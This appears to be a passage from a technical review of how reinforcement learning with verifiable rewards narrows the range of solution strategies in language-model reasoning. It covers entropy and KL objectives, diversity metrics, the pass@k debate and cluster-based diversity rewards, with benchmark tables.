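| Expected reward plus a reward for distinct strategies | 50/50 | 2 |

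**Expected reward.** Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this objective as completely flat over the policies that are always correct, whatever their mix of A and B. But training may still change the ratio on its way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified policy with one logit per outcome. If outcomes $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, gradient ascent gives

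$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Two correct outcomes have the same advantage, so the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the other. In the geometry problem, the three outcomes are coordinates, similar triangles and failure. The ratio of coordinates to similar triangles starts at 9 to 1, then rises to about 25 to 1 at 90 percent accuracy and about 80 to 1 at 99 percent. After that it grows more slowly, because advantages approach zero as failures disappear.

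The probabilities on the right-hand side come from the ordinary policy gradient. They drop out under the natural policy gradient, so two equally good outcomes would keep their ratio, apart from sampling noise. Sinha and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm.

Solutions that share a strategy seem to become more or less likely together, even though a language model doesn't have one logit per strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, took correct solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and calculated how reinforcing one would change the probability of another. Reinforcing a solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on those that used different methods.

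**KL penalty.** With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Every correct response has the same reward $r(y)$, so the best policy multiplies each one's starting probability by the same factor, and the ratio of strategy A to strategy B among correct responses stays the same. As the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, wrong responses disappear and the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to its correct responses. If 99 percent of those used A, the best policy also uses A 99 percent of the time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings therefore give training a target with little diversity. They also point out that weakening the penalty doesn't help a rare strategy catch up, because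 $\beta$ doesn't affect the ratio between equally rewarded responses.

The penalty may not even preserve the starting ratio, because a real network can't represent every distribution. If the network can't be both accurate and varied, a weak penalty favors accuracy. Dymetman illustrates this using a toy problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps the three correct responses in the starting model's proportions. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single response. For any $\beta$ below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher, because its extra accuracy outweighs the penalty for moving further from the starting model.

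Strategies can also differ in reliability. Suppose strategy A works 95 percent of the time and strategy B 85 percent, and the policy can choose between them but can't control whether an attempt succeeds. If the starting model uses both equally, the best policy under a KL penalty uses A 88 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and more than 99.99 percent at $\beta = 0.01$. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the KL penalty and for a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. Neither penalty can prevent the policy from concentrating on the best strategy once that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty's weight.

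**Sequence entropy over correct responses.** Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add a term they call effective entropy, which leaves out wrong responses:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

For coefficients up to 1, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all correct responses. Each of the 1,000 phrasings gets 0.1 percent, so A's 900 phrasings get 90 percent in total. A method's share depends on how many ways it can be written up, which has little to do with how useful it is. If all responses have the same length, token entropy over the correct ones leads to the same split.

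Excluding wrong responses from the entropy term makes a large difference. If it covered all responses and a billion of them were wrong, the best policy would give a wrong response 98 percent of the time with a coefficient of 0.1, and 0.2 percent of the time with a coefficient of 0.05. This sensitivity helps explain why it is so hard to find a workable coefficient for an ordinary entropy bonus.

Effective entropy does not count strategies, but rewarding it seems to preserve some of them. Fu and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without an effective-entropy term on 441 problems from MATH500. They took eight correct solutions per problem from each model, so that higher accuracy couldn't inflate the count, and grouped the solutions by approach. The effective number of strategies was 2.24 with the term and 1.97 with GRPO alone.

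Strategy entropy is highest when strategies A and B are equally common, however many phrasings each has. To encourage this balance, Hu and colleagues use a language model judge to group rollouts by strategy, then give correct rollouts with a rare strategy more weight than correct rollouts with a common one.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing an outcome's reward by its frequency, which gives equally good outcomes equal shares in their simplified policy. The split between strategies A and B then depends on what counts as an outcome. It is 90/10 if each exact response is a separate outcome and 50/50 if each strategy is. If the outcome is the final answer, the method does not balance A and B, because both lead to the same answer.

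An even split between strategies A and B isn't always worth pursuing. If a model uses A in 90 percent of samples and B in 10 percent, 16 samples have an 81 percent chance of including B at least once. That chance drops to 15 percent if the split is 99/1.

### What happens in trained models

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, with each of six objectives: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. In the table, accuracy is averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and "strategies kept" is the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the starting model's. The Clip-Cov results for the larger model come from a checkpoint before training broke down.

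| Objective | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | MATH500 pass@64, 3B | MATH500 pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1 | 19.5 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 33.4 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 28.6 | 93.2 | – | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 35.7 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
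| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 31.0 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 31.4 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

Entropy and accuracy had no stable relationship in these experiments. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its single-answer accuracy on MATH500 was within three points of GRPO's at both model sizes. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored over four points lower. On the larger model, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy. Some of this change in ranking is probably noise, since each model answered each problem once and several of the benchmarks are small.

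*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that two methods designed to increase diversity, R1-Zero-Div and DQO, raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares token entropy with the entropy of the final answers in 32 responses per problem. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through an unusually long RLVR run, had higher token entropy than its starting model (0.52 versus 0.44) but lower answer entropy (0.66 versus 1.30). In the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, token entropy likewise rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

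The lower answer entropy is mostly a good sign, because both models became much more accurate, and a policy that is right more often gives fewer different wrong answers. Answer entropy also can't detect a lost strategy, since correct solutions to the same problem normally share an answer. But the results show that higher token entropy can accompany less varied final answers.

### More entropy in failures, fewer strategies among successes

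In Yu and colleagues' runs, failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints, one for each combination of objective and model size. Hard problems could have produced this pattern by causing both more failures and more uncertainty. To rule that out, they repeated the comparison using only problems with at least eight successes and eight failures, which left 40 to 57 problems per endpoint. Failures still had higher entropy at every endpoint, and the confidence interval excluded equality at all but the two GTPO endpoints. A method that keeps entropy high may therefore be preserving a lot of uncertainty in failed attempts.

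Fu and colleagues observed this with a method that reduces the weight of updates on low-probability tokens. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's token entropy rose sharply while its accuracy leveled off or declined. Its effective entropy, which is measured only on correct responses, stayed below that of a model trained with an ordinary entropy bonus.

The covariance formula also applies in the same way to a token in a failed attempt, a change of wording and a choice between methods, even though it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of the 44 intervals between checkpoints that Yu and colleagues tested. Its median error in the size of the change was 12.7 percent.

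Every endpoint for which Yu and colleagues could report a result had fewer effective strategies than the starting model, although EP-GRPO's loss on the smaller model was only 0.1 percent. How serious these losses are depends on how many effective strategies the model started with. A policy that keeps 84 percent of them still has 1.7 if it started with 2.0, but only about one if it started with 1.2. Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, that GRPO and similar algorithms are likely to concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. The measured losses look milder than that, unless most problems started with little more than one effective strategy.

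Models trained with objectives that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across the six smaller models and 1.00 across the five larger ones with a pass@64 result. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory, and it rests on very few data points. Four of the six smaller models had a higher pass@64 than their starting model despite having fewer effective strategies, so a small loss of strategies evidently doesn't have to reduce how many problems a model can solve. Single-answer accuracy ranked the models differently. Among the larger models, the DAPO model kept slightly fewer strategies than the GRPO model but scored 77.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.8.

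Yu and colleagues ran each objective once, on one model family and for one pass through the data, so differences of a few points between objectives could easily change in a repeat. Very low entropy may still be a useful warning sign, since GTPO kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. But on the smaller model, Clip-Cov also ended with very low entropy yet kept 96 percent of the effective strategies.

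## How diversity among solutions is measured, and what training does to it

The effective number of strategies depends on the rule for deciding which solutions share a strategy. People can sort a few dozen solutions by hand, but not the thousands a training run produces, so researchers mostly rely on automatic measures. Most of these measures can rise while the number of strategies stays the same or falls.

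### What the measures compare

Word-overlap measures look for short sequences of words that solutions have in common. Bigram distance uses pairs of neighboring tokens. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the collections of pairs in two solutions, the distance is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Jaccard distance, measured here as the fraction of two solutions' distinct adjacent token pairs that appear in only one of them, can be high even when the solutions differ only in how an equation is written. With each symbol as a token, $y = mx + b$ contains five pairs and $mx - y + b = 0$ contains seven. They share two of the ten distinct pairs, so the distance is 0.8, although both equations describe the same line. Self-BLEU, a related measure, scores each solution by how many of its word sequences also occur in the others, so a low score means varied wording.

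Embedding distance uses a separate model to turn each solution into a vector, then compares the vectors' directions. Two solutions to the same problem share a subject, so their vectors tend to be close even if their methods differ, and a change of presentation can move them apart. Another option is to use the policy's own hidden states as the vectors and measure how widely they spread. This avoids the need for a second model, but hidden states also reflect wording, notation and length. Training also changes the network that produces them, so a narrower spread after training doesn't necessarily mean the solutions have become more alike.

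Another measure is the share of equations in a set of solutions that are distinct. If two solutions both write $2x + 10 = 110$, $2x = 100$ and $x = 50$, three of the six equations are distinct and the score is 0.5. If the second solution replaces its middle line with $x = (110-10)/2$, the score rises to 0.67, even though the method is the same. Reasoning path divergence, a more elaborate measure, uses a language model to break each solution into steps, then matches each step to the closest one in the other solution. It still uses embeddings to decide how close two steps are.

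Counting distinct final answers isn't affected by how solutions are worded, but like answer entropy, it doesn't distinguish between two correct methods. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes training methods that give a bonus for rarely seen answers.

*Rebellious Student* (2026) dismisses embedding similarity, word overlap and answer counts, arguing that they measure only surface variation, but it doesn't test them. Testing them would require a set of solutions that people have already sorted by strategy.

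### Human labels and a judge

Lee, Kim and colleagues collected such labels in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They count two correct solutions as following different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (such as coordinates versus classical geometry).

They chose 20 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and prepared four pairs of model-written solutions for each. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labeled the approaches in each of the 80 pairs as "same" or "different", with two independent labels per pair. The labels agreed on 80 percent of pairs. Annotators who guessed would have agreed about half the time, since the researchers had chosen about equal numbers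 of "same" and "different" pairs. Agreement was 91 percent in intermediate algebra but 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a judge, and it matched 85 percent of the final labels (68 of 80). It missed only 2 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, so it can have matched only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, no better than guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85 percent overall, but it missed 7 of the clear pairs and therefore matched about 11 of the disputed ones. The judges are reliable where people find the distinction easy, but the labels give little reason to trust any one verdict on a borderline pair.

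The judge's prompt also affects the count. With early versions, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or in a final check, so Lee and colleagues told it to merge groups whenever a distinction was doubtful. For large sets, the judge sorts up to eight solutions at a time into groups, then sorts one representative from each group. If it misplaces a representative, the whole group moves too, and the test on pairs doesn't cover this kind of error.

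To summarize the groups, Lee and colleagues calculate strategy coverage, the expected number of strategies among $N$ correct solutions. If the judge has sorted $M$ correct solutions into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right).$$

Each term is the chance that a random subset of $N$ solutions contains at least one from that group. With 64 solutions in groups of 60, 3 and 1, and $N = 16$, coverage is $1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83$. The entropy-based effective number of strategies for the same groups is only 1.31, because it gives less weight to rare strategies. Figures from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

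Neither count means much on a problem with only one sensible method. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out. About a third of the MATH training problems qualified, as did 49 percent of OlympiadBench, a harder set, but only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K did.

### Shared text, paraphrase and the tiered test

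The standard measures disagreed with the human labels in both directions. One cause is what Lee and colleagues call scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions to a problem share whatever their method, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. The median word overlap between correct solutions to a problem was 61 percent. Bigram and embedding distance were much worse at separating strategies on problems above that median than on those below it.

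Paraphrase is the other cause. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing the approach. Changing only local wording and notation pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than original pairs with different approaches. Changing the whole style of presentation as well added little distance.

Together, the two effects can make the measured distance larger between solutions that use the same method than between solutions that use different ones. Suppose every solution contains 100 bigrams. Two solutions with different methods share 60 of them, mostly setup, so their distance is 0.57. Two solutions with the same method but different phrasing share 40, so their distance is 0.75.

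Lee and colleagues used a tiered test to check how well the measures rank whole sets of solutions. They used the judge's groups to build pairs of four-solution sets, one containing one more strategy than the other, and checked how often each measure scored the more varied set higher. All five measures did well when comparing sets with one and two strategies, but their success dropped sharply for two versus three and three versus four. The pattern stayed the same when the embedding model, set size or benchmark changed.

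Some of that drop comes from averaging over pairs. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs with different strategies changes as follows:

| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The first comparison therefore contains four times as much difference for a distance measure to detect as the others. A noisy measure would get worse at the later tiers even if it carried some real information about strategy. Lee and colleagues also tested single pairs, which removes the averaging, and the distance measures scored about as well as in the easiest tier. Bigram distance was the best on two of three models, and reasoning path divergence did no better even though it uses an extra language model. These measures can detect that a policy has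 been reduced to a single method, but they are unreliable for detecting that it has lost one of several.

### Why word variety follows entropy

Jin and colleagues report that the diversity of responses closely followed token entropy during training, which seems to contradict the case against token entropy as a measure of diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and measured the diversity of its responses to AIME 2024 problems at successive steps. The rank correlation between diversity and entropy, averaged over the four runs, was 0.88.

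Their diversity measure explains most of the apparent conflict. It multiplies the shares of distinct word sequences of lengths one to five:

$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{n=1}^{5} \frac{\text{distinct sequences of length } n}{\text{all sequences of length } n}$$

They also used Self-BLEU. Both metrics measure wording, and a policy with higher next-token entropy will vary its wording more. The measured responses included incorrect ones. With ordinary GRPO, this model solves only about 31 percent of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, so much of the measured variety was probably among incorrect responses.

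The correlation also describes changes within a run, where entropy and word variety can rise and fall together during training, so it doesn't show that the method with the highest final entropy keeps the most strategies. Jin and colleagues provide good evidence that entropy tracks varied wording, which is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that varied wording is weak evidence of varied strategies.

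### The dispute over pass@k

The best-known evidence that training narrows a model measures diversity only indirectly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models overtook them as the number of samples, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percent at $k = 128$. The DAPO model also had a large lead at small $k$ but lost it as $k$ rose.

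With so many samples, a model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Most of these successes evidently weren't lucky guesses, though the AIME sample is very small.

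Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a result consistent with this view. The experiment used 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterward. Before training, the model solved 24 percent of them with one random sample, 91 percent with 16 and all 29 with 64. These problems are easy, so the experiment doesn't establish what training adds on hard ones.

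Other results contradict the general claim. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced the crossover on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after training than before at every $k$ tested. On Zebra puzzles, logic puzzles that are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics, training expanded the set of solvable problems at both sizes. According to the paper, pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

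Another reply is that most training runs are too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems from five domains for about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep entropy from collapsing, it combined clip-higher with a small KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, although some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. These results show that a model can keep improving long after the usual stopping point. However, Yue and colleagues never disputed gains in pass@1, and these results don't refute their claim, which concerns large $k$.

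Average pass@k can also fall while a model is learning to solve new problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that further updates on problems the model already solves concentrate probability on its favored solutions without expanding what it can solve. If the model loses the ability to solve ten problems this way while learning to solve five others, its average pass@k falls.

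Pass@k is only indirect evidence about strategies. It counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it doesn't measure whether the model has lost a second method for a problem it still solves. In Lee and colleagues' GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@32 on OlympiadBench rose from 60.3 to 64.4 percent while strategy coverage on MATH problems fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Pass@k can also fall when no strategies are lost. If a model has one method for a hard problem and its success rate per attempt drops from 2 to 0.5 percent, pass@128 falls from 92 to 47 percent.

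### Where in a solution the variety disappears

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids most of these measurement problems by studying Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could count how many a policy finds. They trained one model with PPO and took checkpoints of another, trained with GRPO, from a public collection. All figures in the table are percentages.

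| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found in 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

The policies became more accurate but found fewer solutions. Coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent even on the 58 puzzles that the PPO policy solved at both steps, so the loss isn't due only to puzzles it stopped solving.

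Zhou and Li then tested whether the policy no longer started the missing solutions or could no longer finish them. They call the first number and operation of a solution its entrance. They took valid solutions written by their program and compared the probabilities that an early and a late checkpoint gave to each token. In the PPO run, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats before the first operation and by 0.28 nats afterward, a ratio of 16. The average early token became 90 times less likely, and the average later token 1.3 times. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11. The largest single drop in the PPO run was at the first number, so the shift was not limited to introductory wording.

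Supplying a solution's entrance, such as "4 ×", tested whether a policy could finish the solution. The late PPO policy completed a solution with a chosen entrance 1.8 percent of the time on its own and 21.2 percent when the entrance was supplied. Some increase is inevitable because the prompt has already chosen the entrance, so a better test is to compare the early and late policies. Given the same entrances, the early policy completed only 11.3 percent. The late policy could also still finish solutions it had stopped starting. When given entrances to 28 groups of solutions that it had never entered in 320 free attempts, it succeeded 53 percent of the time.

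Zhou and Li's explanation is the same self-reinforcing effect that Sinha and colleagues derived for whole outcomes, applied to entrances. An entrance with a 1 percent probability gets one-fiftieth of the push that an equally successful entrance with a 50 percent probability gets. If a rare entrance does badly early on, it may lose so much probability that later improvement in the arithmetic hardly helps it recover.

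In Countdown, a different first operation is a much smaller difference than a different mathematical strategy, and the PPO run used only one rollout per problem. The evidence from ordinary mathematics is less exact but supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Li tested Qwen2.5 models from the same training project as many of Yue and colleagues' models, and recorded the first calculation in each of 64 solutions per problem. The entropy of that choice fell by 30 percent at 7 billion parameters and 41 percent at 14 billion, while pass@64 barely changed, rising from 75.4 to 76.0 percent for the smaller model and staying at 77.4 percent for the larger one.

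One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given the number left after several changes. The 7-billion-parameter starting model worked backward from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation for the unknown. Both models had a pass@64 of 100 percent on this problem.

Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the starting model had found. The trained models reached a correct answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500, so most of the openings they no longer produced still worked. They failed more often on MATH500, the harder benchmark, where longer solutions leave more room for error after the opening.

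Some of the lost variety could be recovered without more training. Blending some of the late PPO policy's later layers with weights from step 50 raised the share of Countdown solutions found in 64 samples from 11.1 to 15.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Drawing half the samples from the step-50 model raised that share to 21.1 percent but lowered pass@1 from 27.8 to 16.1 percent. Prompting the late policy for a different method had little effect.

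The narrowing isn't inevitable. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised training and preference training before RLVR. From the supervised stage to the end of RLVR, its pass@1 rose from 44.7 to 61.3 percent and its pass@64 from 78.1 to 82.8 percent, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in both its data and its training stages, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two preserved the variety.

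### Varied reasoning that ignores the problem

All these measures compare solutions to the same problem. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called template collapse, which appears only when comparing reasoning across problems. The researchers trained language models as agents that act over several turns and reason before each action. Some agents wrote varied reasoning that had little to do with their situation, even though entropy stayed stable.

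If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies for a given input $X$, and it is the quantity that entropy metrics in training estimate. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Suppose an agent faces 64 equally common situations and always picks at random from the same 100 texts. Its conditional entropy is 4.61 nats and its mutual information is zero. An agent with a separate set of 100 texts for each situation has the same conditional entropy, but its mutual information is 4.16 nats.

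To detect the difference, Wang, Gui and colleagues calculate how likely the policy would be to write each piece of reasoning under every input in the batch. They check how often the true input gives the highest likelihood. With 64 inputs, a fully collapsed agent would score 1.6 percent, the rate of random guessing. A high score is less conclusive, since a template that copies a few numbers from the input would also be easy to match to its input.

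In their experiments, a measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. They trace the collapse to inputs whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. The reward signal is weak on these inputs, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus are as strong as on any other. An entropy bonus can therefore keep the reasoning varied even as that reasoning loses its connection to the task. Training only on the inputs with the largest differences in reward made reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

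## How explicit diversity rewards are built

A developer who wants a policy to keep several strategies can pay for them directly, with a reward that depends on how a rollout compares with the others in its group. Most of these explicit diversity rewards follow the same recipe:

1. Check which rollouts are correct.
2. Compare the rollouts and score each one by how much it differs from the rest.
3. Set the score aside for wrong rollouts, so that the policy can't earn anything by being wrong in an unusual way.
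4. Combine the score with the correctness reward and update the policy as usual.

GRPO already samples a group of solutions for every problem, so a diversity reward can compare them without extra rollouts. Methods differ in how they measure the difference between solutions. Some sort the rollouts into clusters and favor those in small clusters, while others measure distances between texts or between their numerical representations.

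### Rewards based on clusters

Hu and colleagues call their method Uniqueness-Aware RL. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, such as a 72-billion-parameter model for a 7-billion-parameter policy. It reads all eight rollouts for a problem and groups them by high-level approach, and two further prompts turn its written answer into a list of cluster numbers. If rollout $i$ is in a cluster of $f_i$ rollouts, its advantage becomes

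$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose five rollouts in a group of eight are correct using strategy A, one is correct using strategy B, and two are wrong, each alone in its cluster. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives every correct rollout an advantage of 0.577 and every wrong one −1.732. With $\alpha = 1$, the advantage of each A solution drops to 0.115 while that of the B solution stays at 0.577, so the five A solutions together receive as much as the single B solution.

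The judge also clusters wrong rollouts. If one of them had attempted strategy A, it would have joined A's cluster, and its penalty would have shrunk from −1.732 to −0.289. A failed attempt at an unusual strategy keeps the full penalty. The method therefore protects rare strategies that already work, but it discourages those that don't work yet more than it discourages failed attempts at common strategies.

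DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a trained classifier instead of a judge. The classifier decides whether two responses are equivalent. A rollout's diversity is the share of the other rollouts that differ from it, and this share multiplies the reward:

$$r_i' = r_i \times \frac{\text{number of rollouts that differ from } i}{G-1}$$

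DARLING then subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same group of eight, each A solution differs from three of the other seven rollouts and earns 0.429. The B solution earns 1, and the wrong rollouts earn 0. The average is 0.393, so the advantage is 0.036 for each A solution, 0.607 for the B solution and −0.393 for each wrong rollout.

Multiplying the reward by a diversity score before subtracting the group average can give a correct rollout a negative advantage. With six A solutions, one B solution and one wrong rollout, each A solution gets a reward of 0.286, which is below the group average of 0.339, so training makes A less likely even though it is correct. Uniqueness-Aware RL avoids this because it divides the advantage by a positive number, which never changes its sign.

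The order of the two operations also matters when every rollout is correct. In a group with seven A solutions and one B solution, all GRPO advantages are zero, and they stay zero when divided by cluster size. Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore gets no training signal from this group, although B is close to disappearing. DARLING gives each A solution a reward of 0.143 and the B solution a reward of 1, which produces advantages of −0.107 and 0.75. Among all-correct groups, its signal vanishes only when all clusters are the same size. A group of eight A solutions is one such case, so DARLING can protect a rare strategy only while that strategy still appears in the rollouts.

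Other work applies similar rewards outside competition mathematics. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models on industrial optimization problems using three strategies, and gives successful rollouts a larger bonus when their strategy is less frequent. It adds another bonus for programs that share a strategy but behave differently when run. *REI* (2026) describes SPOD, which labels outputs by method family and corrects imbalances in reward between families.

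### What a reward of 1/n adds up to

Suppose each correct rollout earns $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of correct rollouts in the group that share its strategy. The five A solutions earn 0.2 each and the B solution earns 1, for a total of 2, which is the number of strategies found. The same is true of any group, because $n$ rollouts that each earn $1/n$ contribute exactly 1:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \frac{1}{n_i} = \sum_{s\ \text{found}} n_s\cdot\frac{1}{n_s} = \text{number of strategies found}$$

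If a rollout succeeds with strategy $s$ with probability $p_s$, the expected total for a group of $G$ is

$$\sum_s \big[1-(1-p_s)^G\big].$$

Suppose a policy always answers correctly, using one of two strategies. Over eight rollouts, it uses 1.08 distinct strategies on average if it splits 99/1 between them, 1.57 if it splits 90/10, and 1.99 if it splits evenly. The correctness reward is the same in all three cases, but the $1/n$ reward is highest for the even split.

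A policy that maximized only this total could become much less accurate. Suppose A always works and B works half the time. The best policy would then use B in 62 percent of its attempts, to make up for B's failures, and its accuracy would be 69 percent instead of 100. A developer who cares about single answers needs to weight correctness more heavily or keep the diversity term small. (The exponent $\alpha$ in Uniqueness-Aware RL does something similar. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an A solution in the worked group keeps an advantage of 0.258.)

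None of these rewards can reinforce a strategy that isn't in the group. If a policy uses a strategy in 1 percent of its rollouts, 92 percent of groups of eight won't contain it. Comparing rollouts can make a rare strategy more common when it appears in a group, but can't bring back one that the policy no longer samples.

### Results for cluster-based rewards

Hu and colleagues summarized their results by averaging pass@k over all values of $k$ up to a limit. They trained Qwen3-8B with 8 rollouts per problem and compared their method with GRPO, DAPO and Wang and colleagues' method, which trains only on high-entropy "forking" tokens. The mathematics test has 856 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark, and the physics test has 236 problems.

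| Training | HLE mathematics, $k$ to 64 | HLE mathematics, $k$ to 128 | Physics, $k$ to 64 | Physics, $k$ to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.352 | 0.371 |
| GRPO | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| DAPO | 0.201 | 0.258 | 0.361 | 0.375 |
| Forking tokens | 0.205 | 0.261 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.217 | 0.264 | 0.365 | 0.381 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL has the highest score in every column, but its margins over the token-level methods are tiny. On HLE with $k$ up to 128, it scores 0.264, compared with 0.261 for forking tokens and 0.258 for DAPO, which are gaps of about three and five questions out of 856. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 0.015. Testing both models on the same questions cancels some of this error, but a difference of 0.003 could easily disappear or reverse in a second training run. The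 0.022 lead over plain GRPO is more convincing.

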